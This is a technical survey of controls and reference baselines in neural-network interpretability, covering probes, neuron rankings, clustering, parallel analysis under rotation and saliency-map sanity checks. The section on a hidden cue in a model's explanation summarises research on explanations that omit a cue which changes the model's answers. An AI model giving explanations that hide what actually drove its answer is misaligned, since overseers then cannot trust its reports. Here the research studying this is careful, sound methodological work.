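*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turned the untrained baseline into a formal test. It compared linear probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes classified words by part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

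An untrained model can do well at this because it still gives each token its own vector. Averaging these vectors over a review gives roughly a random projection of its word counts, from which a probe can learn that "awful" is negative. The result shows that beating chance is not enough to support claims about what training has added. It does not show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, because the probes had only 1,000 examples and BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

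Shuffling the labels across all examples is an even weaker control. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on held-out data, so this control mainly detects errors such as the same example appearing in both training and test data. It is more informative if the shuffle preserves the relationship between the labels and another property that could explain the probe's accuracy.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only the vector's position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat this control.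 On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, their average advantage was 0.284 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained L2 probes on five language models to detect factors that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. For these two factors, accuracy approached 90% in the larger models, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. For the controlled part of the data, they also tested each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising the scenarios.

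The probes also generally beat a 64-dimensional random projection, which reduces a vector to 64 random weighted sums. But a random projection weakens a signal without destroying it. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with equal noise in every direction, 64 random sums keep about one eighth of the distance between two classes. A probe on the full layer should therefore do better for almost any property that the layer represents. A classifier based on word frequencies is a better test, because it shows how well the property can be predicted without the model. In the three larger models, the probes beat this classifier in most layers.

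### Rankings of neurons

Researchers also use probes to rank neurons by how much they reveal about a property. They usually judge a ranking by the accuracy of a probe that uses only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They compared three rankings:

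- the size of each neuron's weight in a linear probe;
- a greedy search with a Gaussian probe, which assumes bell-shaped activations;
- the difference between the neuron's average activations for different labels, which needs no probe.

They then tried each ranking, its reverse and a random ranking with both probes, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In almost half of them, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking. In the others, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its supposedly best ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, but it was less selective, so some of its success came from memorising words.

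High accuracy from a few neurons is therefore weak evidence for a good ranking. With the probe held fixed, the top-ranked neurons still generally beat random ones. This shows that some neurons are more informative than others, but some arbitrary axes would also be more informative than others. In the layer of 1,000 neurons described above, the ten best coordinates after a rotation hold about 8% of the squared distance between the classes, while ten random ones hold 1%.

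Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 moves it up the ranking by average activations, but down the ranking by weights if the linear probe has no penalty. Anyone who compares rankings should therefore state how they scaled the neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov also edited the top neurons to see which ones the model uses. The ranking by average activations usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests, but it was the most effective for editing. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting this ranking's top 50 neurons in layer 2 changed 37% of the model's predictions to another form of the correct word. The information a probe reads most easily is therefore not always the information the model uses.

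### A hidden cue in a model's explanation

Editing activations along a direction found by a probe can show whether the model uses it, but this test also needs a control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, provides a case where the choice of control decided the verdict. He gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 63.8 percentage points, but only 0.43% of the model's explanations mentioned the cue. The experiment tested whether the model nevertheless uses the cue when it produces the explanation:

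1. Run each question with a cue naming option X and again with a cue naming another wrong option, Y. Record the difference between the two residual-stream vectors at the end of the question prompt.
2. Model this difference as β_Y − β_X, with one vector β for each option, and fit these vectors by least squares. On held-out questions, they accounted for about 95% of the variation in the differences.
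3. For a held-out question, let v be β_Y − β_X scaled to length 1. Remove this direction from the activation vector h by replacing h with h − (h·v)v.
4. Measure how far the probabilities for the explanation's first token move towards those obtained with cue Y. A value of 1 means as far as actually changing the cue.

The effect was 0.0028 (95% confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which was clearly above zero but only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue.

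The first control was a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations. The cue direction had a larger effect than this control in all three random seeds, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The second control was a direction fitted after shuffling the option labels separately for each training question. It reproduced 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect. The criterion set in advance was an upper confidence limit below 50% for this share, so the claim failed. The shuffled direction's median edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue direction's, so a difference in edit size does not explain this result.

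The two controls led to different conclusions because they use different vectors. The random direction behaves like a random weighted sum of whole activation vectors, so it mostly reflects differences between questions. Least squares always returns a weighted sum of its input data, here the differences caused by changing the cue, so shuffling the labels changes the weights but keeps the differences. Beating the random direction therefore shows only that directions affected by the cue matter more to the explanation than typical directions. The real direction must also clearly beat the shuffled one to show that the explanation depends on *which* option the cue names.

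For the same reason, the shuffled control is strict. With at most seven options, the differences between the β vectors span at most six dimensions, which contain about 95% of the variation in the data. A shuffled direction will lie mostly in the same space, so it can remove real information about the cue. The failed test is evidence that most of the effect is not specific to the named option, but the effect may still depend on the cue. Eftekharizadeh also concludes only that use of the cue is "not established".

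One other model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test with a different edit, which replaced the component along v with its value under the other cue. But although all the directions had length 1, edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random direction. This difference in size alone could explain the result.

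Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the size of the edits. They edited activations along their probe directions and tested whether judgments of responsibility and blame moved as psychological theory predicts. An edit passed if it moved more than half of the judgments as predicted, compared with no edit, a random direction and a direction from shuffled labels. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgment passed, including all those for intention and duty. Their shuffled control was probably easier to beat than Eftekharizadeh's, because an L2 probe trained on shuffled labels is a weighted sum of whole activation vectors, not of differences caused by the factor.

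## Clusters of neurons and counts of components

Unlike probing, clustering and component counting look for structure without labels. Clustering sorts inputs or neurons into groups, and component counting estimates how many directions in a layer carry more than noise. Clustering returns groups even when the data has none. For example, k-means will divide pure noise into 12 clusters if we set k to 12. Researchers therefore usually compare the result with a *reference*, made by shuffling the data or simulating similar data. The reference has its own invariances, which may differ from those of the measurement.

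### Clustering the inputs

k-means looks for the grouping with the lowest cost, which is the total squared distance from the points to the centres of their clusters. For a cluster of m points, this equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, divided by m. The cost therefore depends only on distances, which rotation preserves. Standardising the coordinates changes them.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents four inputs as A = (0, 0), B = (0, 2), C = (3, 0) and D = (3, 2), the corners of a rectangle. The table gives the cost of two ways to split them into pairs. An uneven split always has a higher cost than the better of these two.

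| Change to the activations | Cost of {A, B} and {C, D} | Cost of {A, C} and {B, D} | k-means answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | {A, B} and {C, D} |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 4 | 9 | {A, B} and {C, D} |
| Double the second neuron | 16 | 9 | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| Standardise | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Rotate by 45 degrees, then standardise | 2.5 | 5.5 | {A, B} and {C, D} |

Before the rotation, standardising turns the rectangle into a square, so the k-means result depends on the random starting centres. After the rotation, both neurons have the same standard deviation, so standardising shrinks the rectangle without changing its shape. k-means on standardised activations is therefore not invariant to rotation, and a rotation check on such a pipeline can fail even if the code is correct.

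Single-linkage clustering depends only on the order of the distances. It starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. Each step only compares distances, so any change that keeps their order gives the same tree of merges. For vectors of length 1, for example, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so both measures produce the same tree.

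Average linkage lacks this property because it compares mean distances. Distances of 2.1 and 3.9 have a lower mean than two distances of 3.1, but their squares have a higher mean, so squaring all the distances can change which clusters merge. Doubling the second neuron in the rectangle changes the order of the distances, so single linkage also pairs A with C instead of B.

### Clustering the neurons

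The same algorithms can group the columns of a representation matrix instead of its rows. Each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its activations on the inputs, so neurons that respond alike lie close together. Rotation does not preserve these groups, because it replaces the neurons with weighted sums of the original ones. If two neurons have identical activations a, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives one neuron with activations √2 × a and one whose activation is always zero.

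Rotation can remove every correlation between neurons. If we use the principal components as the new axes, no two columns correlate, however tightly the original neurons clustered. A claim that a layer contains groups of correlated neurons is therefore a claim about particular axes, and in a residual stream it needs separate evidence that those axes are special.

### Clusters in network weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons using only the weights. They treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. In convolutional networks, they counted each channel as one neuron and measured the strength of a link by summing the absolute weights in the filter between two channels.

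They measured how well the graph divides into clusters with the *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ (link strength leaving cluster i) / (total link strength of the neurons in cluster i)

A link inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. Suppose we pick a cluster at random, and then pick one of its link ends with probability proportional to the link's strength. The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the probability that this link leaves the cluster. A low n-cut means that links are strong within clusters and weak between them.

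Finding the best division is computationally hard, so they approximated it using spectral clustering with 12 clusters. This method gives each neuron coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, then runs k-means on those coordinates. To make the reference, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network the same way. Shuffling keeps the set of weights in each layer but changes their arrangement.

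The table shows how many trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles. The last four columns give the regularisation used in training. Pruning removed 90% of the weights.

| Network | Pruned? | No regularisation | Dropout | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two sets of small images | no | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| | yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
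| Small convolutional, same images | no | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| | yes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | no | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | yes | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Six large pretrained ImageNet networks each had more strongly clustered weights than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Clusters in the weights are therefore common but far from universal, and they depend heavily on how the network was trained.

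A trained network can cluster better than all of its shuffles and still have weak clusters. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST with dropout and pruning, the chance of leaving a cluster was 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling. In ResNet-50, the n-cut was 4.125 and the shuffles averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The difference is 60 standard deviations but only 1.4% of the n-cut. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

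The L1 results also show that a shuffled network can be an odd baseline. In pruned MNIST networks trained with L1, the n-cut was 10.06, but the shuffles averaged 2.72, which makes the trained networks look less clusterable than their shuffles. This is probably because the few large weights that remain form connected paths through the trained network, while shuffling scatters them into nearly separate pieces that are easy to cut apart.

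Three further controls help to explain where the clusters come from:

- **Shuffling only the nonzero weights** keeps the pattern of connections left by pruning. These shuffles had lower n-cuts than full shuffles, but the trained networks they examined had lower ones still. So both the pattern of connections and the size of the remaining weights contribute.
- **Training on random images with random labels** produced no network that beat all its shuffles, as long as there were too many images to memorise. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and beat all their shuffles. The clusters therefore seem to come from learning, not from the optimiser alone.
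- **Changing the number of clusters** to 4, 7 or 10 made little difference, but with 2 clusters none of 40 networks beat its shuffles.

### Rescaling can create clusters

The n-cut does not depend on the order of the neurons or on the signs or overall scale of the weights. But rescaling single neurons in the way ReLU permits can change it a great deal.

Suppose a chain of four neurons, x → h₁ → h₂ → y, has every weight equal to 1 and is cut in the middle. The link that crosses the cut has strength 1, and the two neurons on each side have a total link strength of 3, so the n-cut is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. Multiplying the incoming weight of h₁ by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3, then doing the reverse for h₂, changes the weights to 3, 1/9 and 3. Their product is still 1, so the network computes the same function, but the n-cut falls to 0.04.

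Filan and colleagues knew of this problem and addressed it in one experiment, where they added a training penalty that was lower for more clustered networks. Training could have reduced this penalty by rescaling neurons, which would not make the network "more modular in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a combined length of √2. With the penalty and pruning, 7 of 10 small networks were more clustered than all their shuffled versions, compared with 4 of 10 without the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

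For ordinary networks, they clustered the weights as training had left them. In networks with batch normalisation, they folded its scaling factor into the weights, but one can still move scale between that factor and the next layer without changing the function. Comparing with shuffled weights does not remove the problem. Rescaling individual neurons makes some columns of a weight matrix large and others small, and shuffling spreads those weights over all the neurons, so both sides of the comparison change, possibly by different amounts. A rewrite check would rescale the neurons by random factors and count how many networks still cluster better than their shuffled versions. Until someone runs it, the results describe the trained weights and not necessarily the functions that the networks compute.

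In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the clusters serve a function. They split each cluster by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They measured how much accuracy fell when they switched a group off, and how consistently its neurons responded to the same features. The clusters were disproportionately likely to be important, but not always more important than random groups on average. Their neurons were reliably more consistent than those in random groups in the features they responded to, but not in the image classes.

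Switching off a neuron has the same effect however we scale it, so rescaling does not change the result of this importance test once we have chosen the clusters. Hod and colleagues also built a second kind of graph, which weights each link by the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activations. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number does not change their order, so clusters based on this graph would necessarily pass the rewrite check.

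### Do neurons in the brain form categories?

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about whether the neurons in a brain area fall into distinct functional types. They describe each neuron by its responses to various conditions and test whether these response profiles form clusters. Neurons are physical objects, so replacing them with rotated mixtures would change the brain. The groups are therefore well defined, and the dispute is largely about what unclustered data would look like.

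Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, concluded that neurons in the rat's posterior parietal cortex do not form categories. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex do. One of its tests, PAIRS, measures the angle between each neuron's profile and those of its nearest neighbours, then compares the median angle with that for random Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. In 2,380 cells, the angles were about two thirds smaller than in the random data.

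Small angles can also come from an elongated cloud of response profiles with no clusters. If responses vary a hundred times more along one axis than along another, most profiles point almost directly along the first axis, in one direction or the other, and so have close neighbours. A newer version of the test, ePAIRS, therefore draws the Gaussian data with a variance structure that matches the real data, as *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* explains.

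In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this principle to 43 regions of the mouse cortex. They described each neuron by its sensitivity to eight variables, such as the side on which a stimulus appeared, the animal's choice and its whisker movements. They ran k-means on these profiles and computed the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They then repeated the analysis on Gaussian data with the same number of neurons, mean and covariance. Only a few regions, all in primary sensory areas, were more clustered than the Gaussian data. Clusters also appeared when they combined neurons from several regions.

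If we apply an invertible linear map to the profiles, Gaussian reference data matched to the new covariance have the same distribution as the old reference data after the same map. The reference therefore introduces no preferred axes. But k-means and the silhouette score still depend on the relative scale of the eight variables, so the conclusion might change if we measured them in different units.

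*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that both prefrontal and parietal neurons differed significantly from Gaussian data on the ePAIRS test. This difference does not prove that the neurons form separate groups. For example, neurons that fire one after another can lie along a curve that winds through many dimensions. They would have closer neighbours than Gaussian data with the same covariance, but no gaps would divide them into groups. Sampling may also matter. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, critics of the evidence for specialised neurons say that single-electrode recordings can miss quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli.

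### Parallel analysis

The Gaussian reference above keeps the covariance and tests for structure beyond it. To count components, researchers instead need a reference with the covariance removed. *Parallel analysis*, which Horn introduced in 1965, is a popular choice. Horn simulated independent columns with the same variances as the data. The version in common use shuffles the data, as *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) explains:

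1. Subtract each column's mean, and compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. These are the variances of the principal components, and together they form the *spectrum*.
2. Shuffle the entries of every column separately, and compute the eigenvalues again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times. For each position in the spectrum, take a high percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues, such as the 95th, as the threshold.
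4. Starting with the largest component, keep each one whose observed eigenvalue exceeds its threshold. Stop at the first that does not.

The method has known biases even when the columns are meaningful. In one early comparison that *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites, about 65% of the method's errors were overestimates. A very large component can instead make the method underestimate, because shuffling preserves the variance that component adds to each column, which raises the thresholds and can hide smaller components. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) lists this sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of existing versions.

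Shuffling columns makes sense when each column has a meaning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies parallel analysis to a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. The first component passed in all seven analyses, and the second passed in none. With six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, below the shuffled threshold of 1.92, although the common rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1 would have retained it. Rotating this table would mix mathematics scores with coding scores, and there is no reason to treat the mixtures as equivalent to the benchmarks. In a language model's residual stream, rotated coordinates can be treated as equivalent to the original ones because the rotated model computes the same function.

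### One component, counted as 0 or 1

Karasan shows why the count can change under such a rotation. Let S be the covariance matrix of the centred activations. Shuffling a column does not change its variance, so the diagonal of S stays the same. Shuffling two columns separately makes their covariance zero on average. The average shuffled covariance matrix is therefore diag(S), which is S with its off-diagonal entries set to zero.

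A rotation R turns S into RᵀSR, which has the same eigenvalues but generally a different diagonal, so the observed spectrum stays the same while the reference changes.

Karasan's example has a single component with variance λ. In the first version, it lies entirely on one neuron:

- The only neuron that varies has variance λ, so the observed spectrum is λ, 0, 0 and so on.
- Shuffling that neuron's activations leaves its variance at λ, and there is no other activity for it to correlate with.
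- Every shuffle therefore has a largest eigenvalue of exactly λ. The observed eigenvalue does not exceed the threshold, so the count is 0.

Now rotate the activations so that the component lies along w = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). The squares of these entries sum to 1, so w has length 1 like the original axis:

- The observed spectrum is still λ, 0, 0 and so on.
- The three neurons have variances of 4λ/9, 4λ/9 and λ/9, and they are perfectly correlated.
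- Shuffling the neurons separately destroys the correlation, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is close to 4λ/9. With 192 inputs, chance correlations raise the 95th percentile to only about 0.5λ.
- The observed λ exceeds this threshold, so the count is 1.

Karasan proves that, with the 95th percentile as the threshold, the count is 1 for any data of this form with at least 40 inputs. The entries of w also sum to 1, as do those of the original axis (1, 0, 0), so a rotation that fixes the all-ones direction can map one to the other. The example therefore also applies to models with LayerNorm.

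The count of 0 is correct by the method's own standard. Parallel analysis detects variance that several columns share, and a component confined to one questionnaire item is not a common factor. But whether a component belongs to one neuron or several depends on the choice of axes.

Any centred representation matrix can be rotated so that the count is 0. The rotation aligns one neuron with the first principal component, so that neuron's variance equals the largest observed eigenvalue. Shuffling preserves this variance, and the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is never smaller than any neuron's variance. The largest eigenvalue after shuffling is therefore always at least as large as the observed one, and the first component fails the test. An analyst who stores activations in principal-component coordinates and then runs parallel analysis will never find any components.

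### Rotating five language models

Karasan tested how much this matters for a method that judges whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method takes a language model's activations on the text, uses parallel analysis to choose the leading components, and measures how much of the activations on the answer lies in the space they span. It classifies the text as containing the evidence if this score reaches a threshold.

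The experiment used five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Karasan rotated each model in five ways, which gave 75 comparisons of 100 texts each. Further controls used only the four models with RMSNorm and their 1,200 texts.

| Change | Component counts that changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, all five models | 79% (median) | 26% (median) |
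| Rotation, four RMSNorm models | 76% (median) | 29% (median) |
| New random seed for the shuffles, no rotation | 74 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |
| Rotation, without standardising the activations | 1,141 of 1,200 | – |

The new seed rules out the randomness of the shuffles as the explanation for the changed decisions. Using more shuffles did not help either. About 87% of the counts changed with 50, 100 or 200 shuffles in the four combinations of model and questions that Karasan examined. More shuffles make the threshold for one set of axes more precise, but different axes still have different thresholds.

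The last row of the table gives the clearest evidence of why rotation changes the counts. The full method standardises the activations first, so a rotation can also change the observed spectrum. Without standardisation, the observed eigenvalues before and after the rotation agreed to about one part in a million, but 95% of the counts still changed, so the shuffled reference must be responsible.

Most of the changes in component counts under the full method were small. The median count was 39 before the rotations and 37 after, and the median change was 2 components. The share of counts that changed therefore makes the instability look larger than it is. The changed decisions matter more in practice, but part of that effect may come from the fixed threshold, which Karasan chose on the original model and did not adjust. Resetting the threshold would correct a general shift in the scores but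 not changes in their order, and the rotation reversed which of two texts scored higher in a median of 10% of questions.

Karasan links the fall from 39 to 37 to rotations that spread variance more evenly over the coordinates. But the full method standardises the activations, so every coordinate has the same variance with or without the rotation. A more plausible cause is the outlier coordinates that language models tend to have. Standardising the original activations shrinks these outliers. After a rotation has spread them over all coordinates, standardising hardly reduces them, so the largest components keep more of the total variance. This leaves less variance for the later components, which are then less likely to exceed their thresholds.

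Two alternative scores do not depend on the axes. One keeps the components that explain 90% of the variance, and the other gives less weight to smaller components instead of cutting them off. Their median ability to tell the two kinds of text apart was 0.697 and 0.712, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.703 for the score based on parallel analysis. The model's own probability for the answer reached 0.689. None of these is a strong detector, but removing the dependence on axes did not measurably reduce performance.

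### What a reference cannot preserve

A better shuffle cannot solve the problem. Karasan proves that no reference built only from the representation matrix can have all three of these properties:

- It keeps the exact set of values of every neuron.
- It is equivariant to rotation, so that rotating the data rotates the reference in the same way.
- It removes the covariance between neurons.

The proof shows that the first two properties rule out the third:

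1. Choose any direction v, and rotate the data so that v becomes the first axis.
2. By the first property, the reference for the rotated data has the same values along this axis as the data.
3. By the second property, the reference for the original data therefore has the same values along v as the original data.
4. This holds for every direction. A theorem by Cramér and Wold states that the distributions along all directions determine the whole distribution.
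5. The reference must therefore contain the same rows as the data, possibly in a different order. Its covariance is the same as that of the data.

An example with two inputs shows the conflict. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) on the first input and (−1, −1) on the second. Shuffling each neuron's column separately can give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each neuron still has the values 1 and −1, but the values along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 change from √2 and −√2 to 0 and 0. If we had rotated the data by 45 degrees first, this diagonal would have been one of the neurons, and shuffling could only have reordered its values.

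Keeping only each neuron's variance, instead of all its values, does not avoid the conflict. By the same argument, a rotation-equivariant reference would then have to preserve the variance in every direction, and these variances determine the covariance matrix. The table shows what four references preserve:

| Reference | Keeps each neuron's values | Equivariant to rotation | Removes covariance |
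|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column separately | yes | no | yes |
| Reorder whole rows | yes | yes | no |
| Gaussian data with the same total variance, equal in all directions | no | yes | yes |
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | no | yes | no |

Using Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions as the reference gives counts that do not depend on the axes. With this reference, however, any unevenness in the spectrum appears as structure, so independent neurons with different variances can also produce components. This reference would give a count of 1 in both versions of Karasan's example.

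The theorem does not apply to references that use outside information, such as activations from a separate control sample. It also requires the full set of rotations, so it covers models with RMSNorm but not those with LayerNorm, for which Karasan gives only the example with w.

Parallel analysis on standardised activations fails the rewrite check in the residual stream, but this does not count against using it where the neurons themselves are meaningful. Inside a ReLU layer, the permitted rewrites only reorder neurons and multiply them by positive numbers. Standardising removes the multiplication, and shuffling the columns separately treats every neuron the same way regardless of order. The count is therefore the same for every permitted rewrite, so the method passes the check there.

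## Saliency maps and gradient-based importance scores

Many interpretability methods start from gradients instead of activations. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes with each quantity it depends on. Gradients with respect to the pixels of an image give *saliency maps*, pictures of which pixels mattered to a prediction. Gradients with respect to the weights give importance scores for parts of the network, such as attention heads. Rewriting a network without changing the function it computes leaves its input gradients unchanged but can change its weight gradients almost arbitrarily.

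### Implementation invariance

An *attribution method* divides a network's output among its input features, usually relative to a *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed that such methods should satisfy *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. Training can produce different weights for the same function, and they argue that attributions should not depend on which weights it produced.

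They illustrate the idea with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the inner ReLU. The order changes the inner value only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0, so f and g are the same function. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. The table shows how several methods divide this output between x₁ and x₂, with (0, 0) as the baseline for methods that need one.

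| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, no share for biases | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

DeepLIFT replaces each slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the baseline. In f, the value inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2. The input x₁ contributes 3 to the rise in the inner value and x₂ contributes −1, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner value rises from 0 to 1 and the ratio is 1, so the scores equal the contributions, 2 and −1.

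Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the layers in proportion to what each neuron contributed. Whether it violates the axiom depends on whether the variant gives biases a share. If biases receive no share, LRP gives the same numbers as DeepLIFT here. If they do, LRP reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network and treats f and g alike.

Plain gradients satisfy the axiom because a function's slope does not depend on how a network computes the function. Sundararajan and colleagues say that DeepLIFT fails the axiom because the chain rule does not hold for ratios of differences. The rule does hold for a single chain of values, since the intermediate difference cancels, but it fails when a step combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

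Gradients are implementation invariant, with a small exception at the corners of ReLU. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but code that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns a gradient of 0 at x = 0 instead of 1. Armenta therefore claims implementation invariance "almost everywhere" for an attribution matrix built from gradient times input.

Implementation invariance alone does not make a good attribution method. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there gives x no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

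attribution to xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution to x is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

Guided backpropagation, a popular method for producing sharp saliency maps, violates the axiom. It computes a gradient but sets negative signals to zero whenever they pass back through a ReLU. At x = −2, it gives 1 for a network that computes x directly but 0 for one that computes the same function as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), because the signal passed back to the second ReLU is −1.

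### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when the input data shift by a constant. If every image x becomes x + m, changing each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m cancels the shift:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

If the same shift is added to every input and the first layer's biases are adjusted to cancel it, all later activations, the output and the gradient stay the same. "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tested this on a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version received pixels between 0 and 1, and the other received the same pixels minus 1. The paper then repeated the test with a chequered box as the shift.

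| Method | Uniform shift | Chequered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | same map | same map |
| Gradient times input | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline filled with the lowest pixel value | same map | changes |
| LRP | changes | changes |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

PatternAttribution passes because it takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a shift does not change. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's maps over noisy copies of the image, passes or fails along with that method.

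Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift to produce a misleading explanation. They drew a cat, calculated the constant shift that would make gradient times input show it for one particular digit, and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline then showed a cat as the explanation for the digit.

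Gradient times input fails because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so pixels with value 0 get no credit. When pixels range from 0 to 1, the black background is 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes the white strokes 0, so only the background and any grey pixels can get credit.

For integrated gradients, the result of the test depends on the baseline. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. If the analyst applies the shift to both the image and the baseline, x − x′ and the gradients along the line between them stay the same, so the map is invariant, even for the cat. Kindermans and colleagues also stress the choice of baseline, and warn that a bad one would be hard to notice in text or audio, where people cannot easily judge a map by eye.

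Inputs can also be re-encoded by scaling instead of shifting. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) points out that preprocessing can change the relative sizes of input gradients. If we divide one pixel by 10 and multiply its first-layer weights by 10, its gradient becomes ten times larger, but gradient times input stays the same. Of these two changes, gradients are invariant only to shifts, gradient times input only to scaling, and integrated gradients to both if the baseline is transformed in the same way as the input.

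### Randomising the weights or the labels

A saliency map can also fail by staying the same when it should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this in two ways. The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time while the others stay trained. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

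"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and of smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. It ran the label-randomisation test only on the smaller networks. It compared the maps using rank correlations, with and without the signs of the attributions, and two measures of visual similarity.

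| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes |
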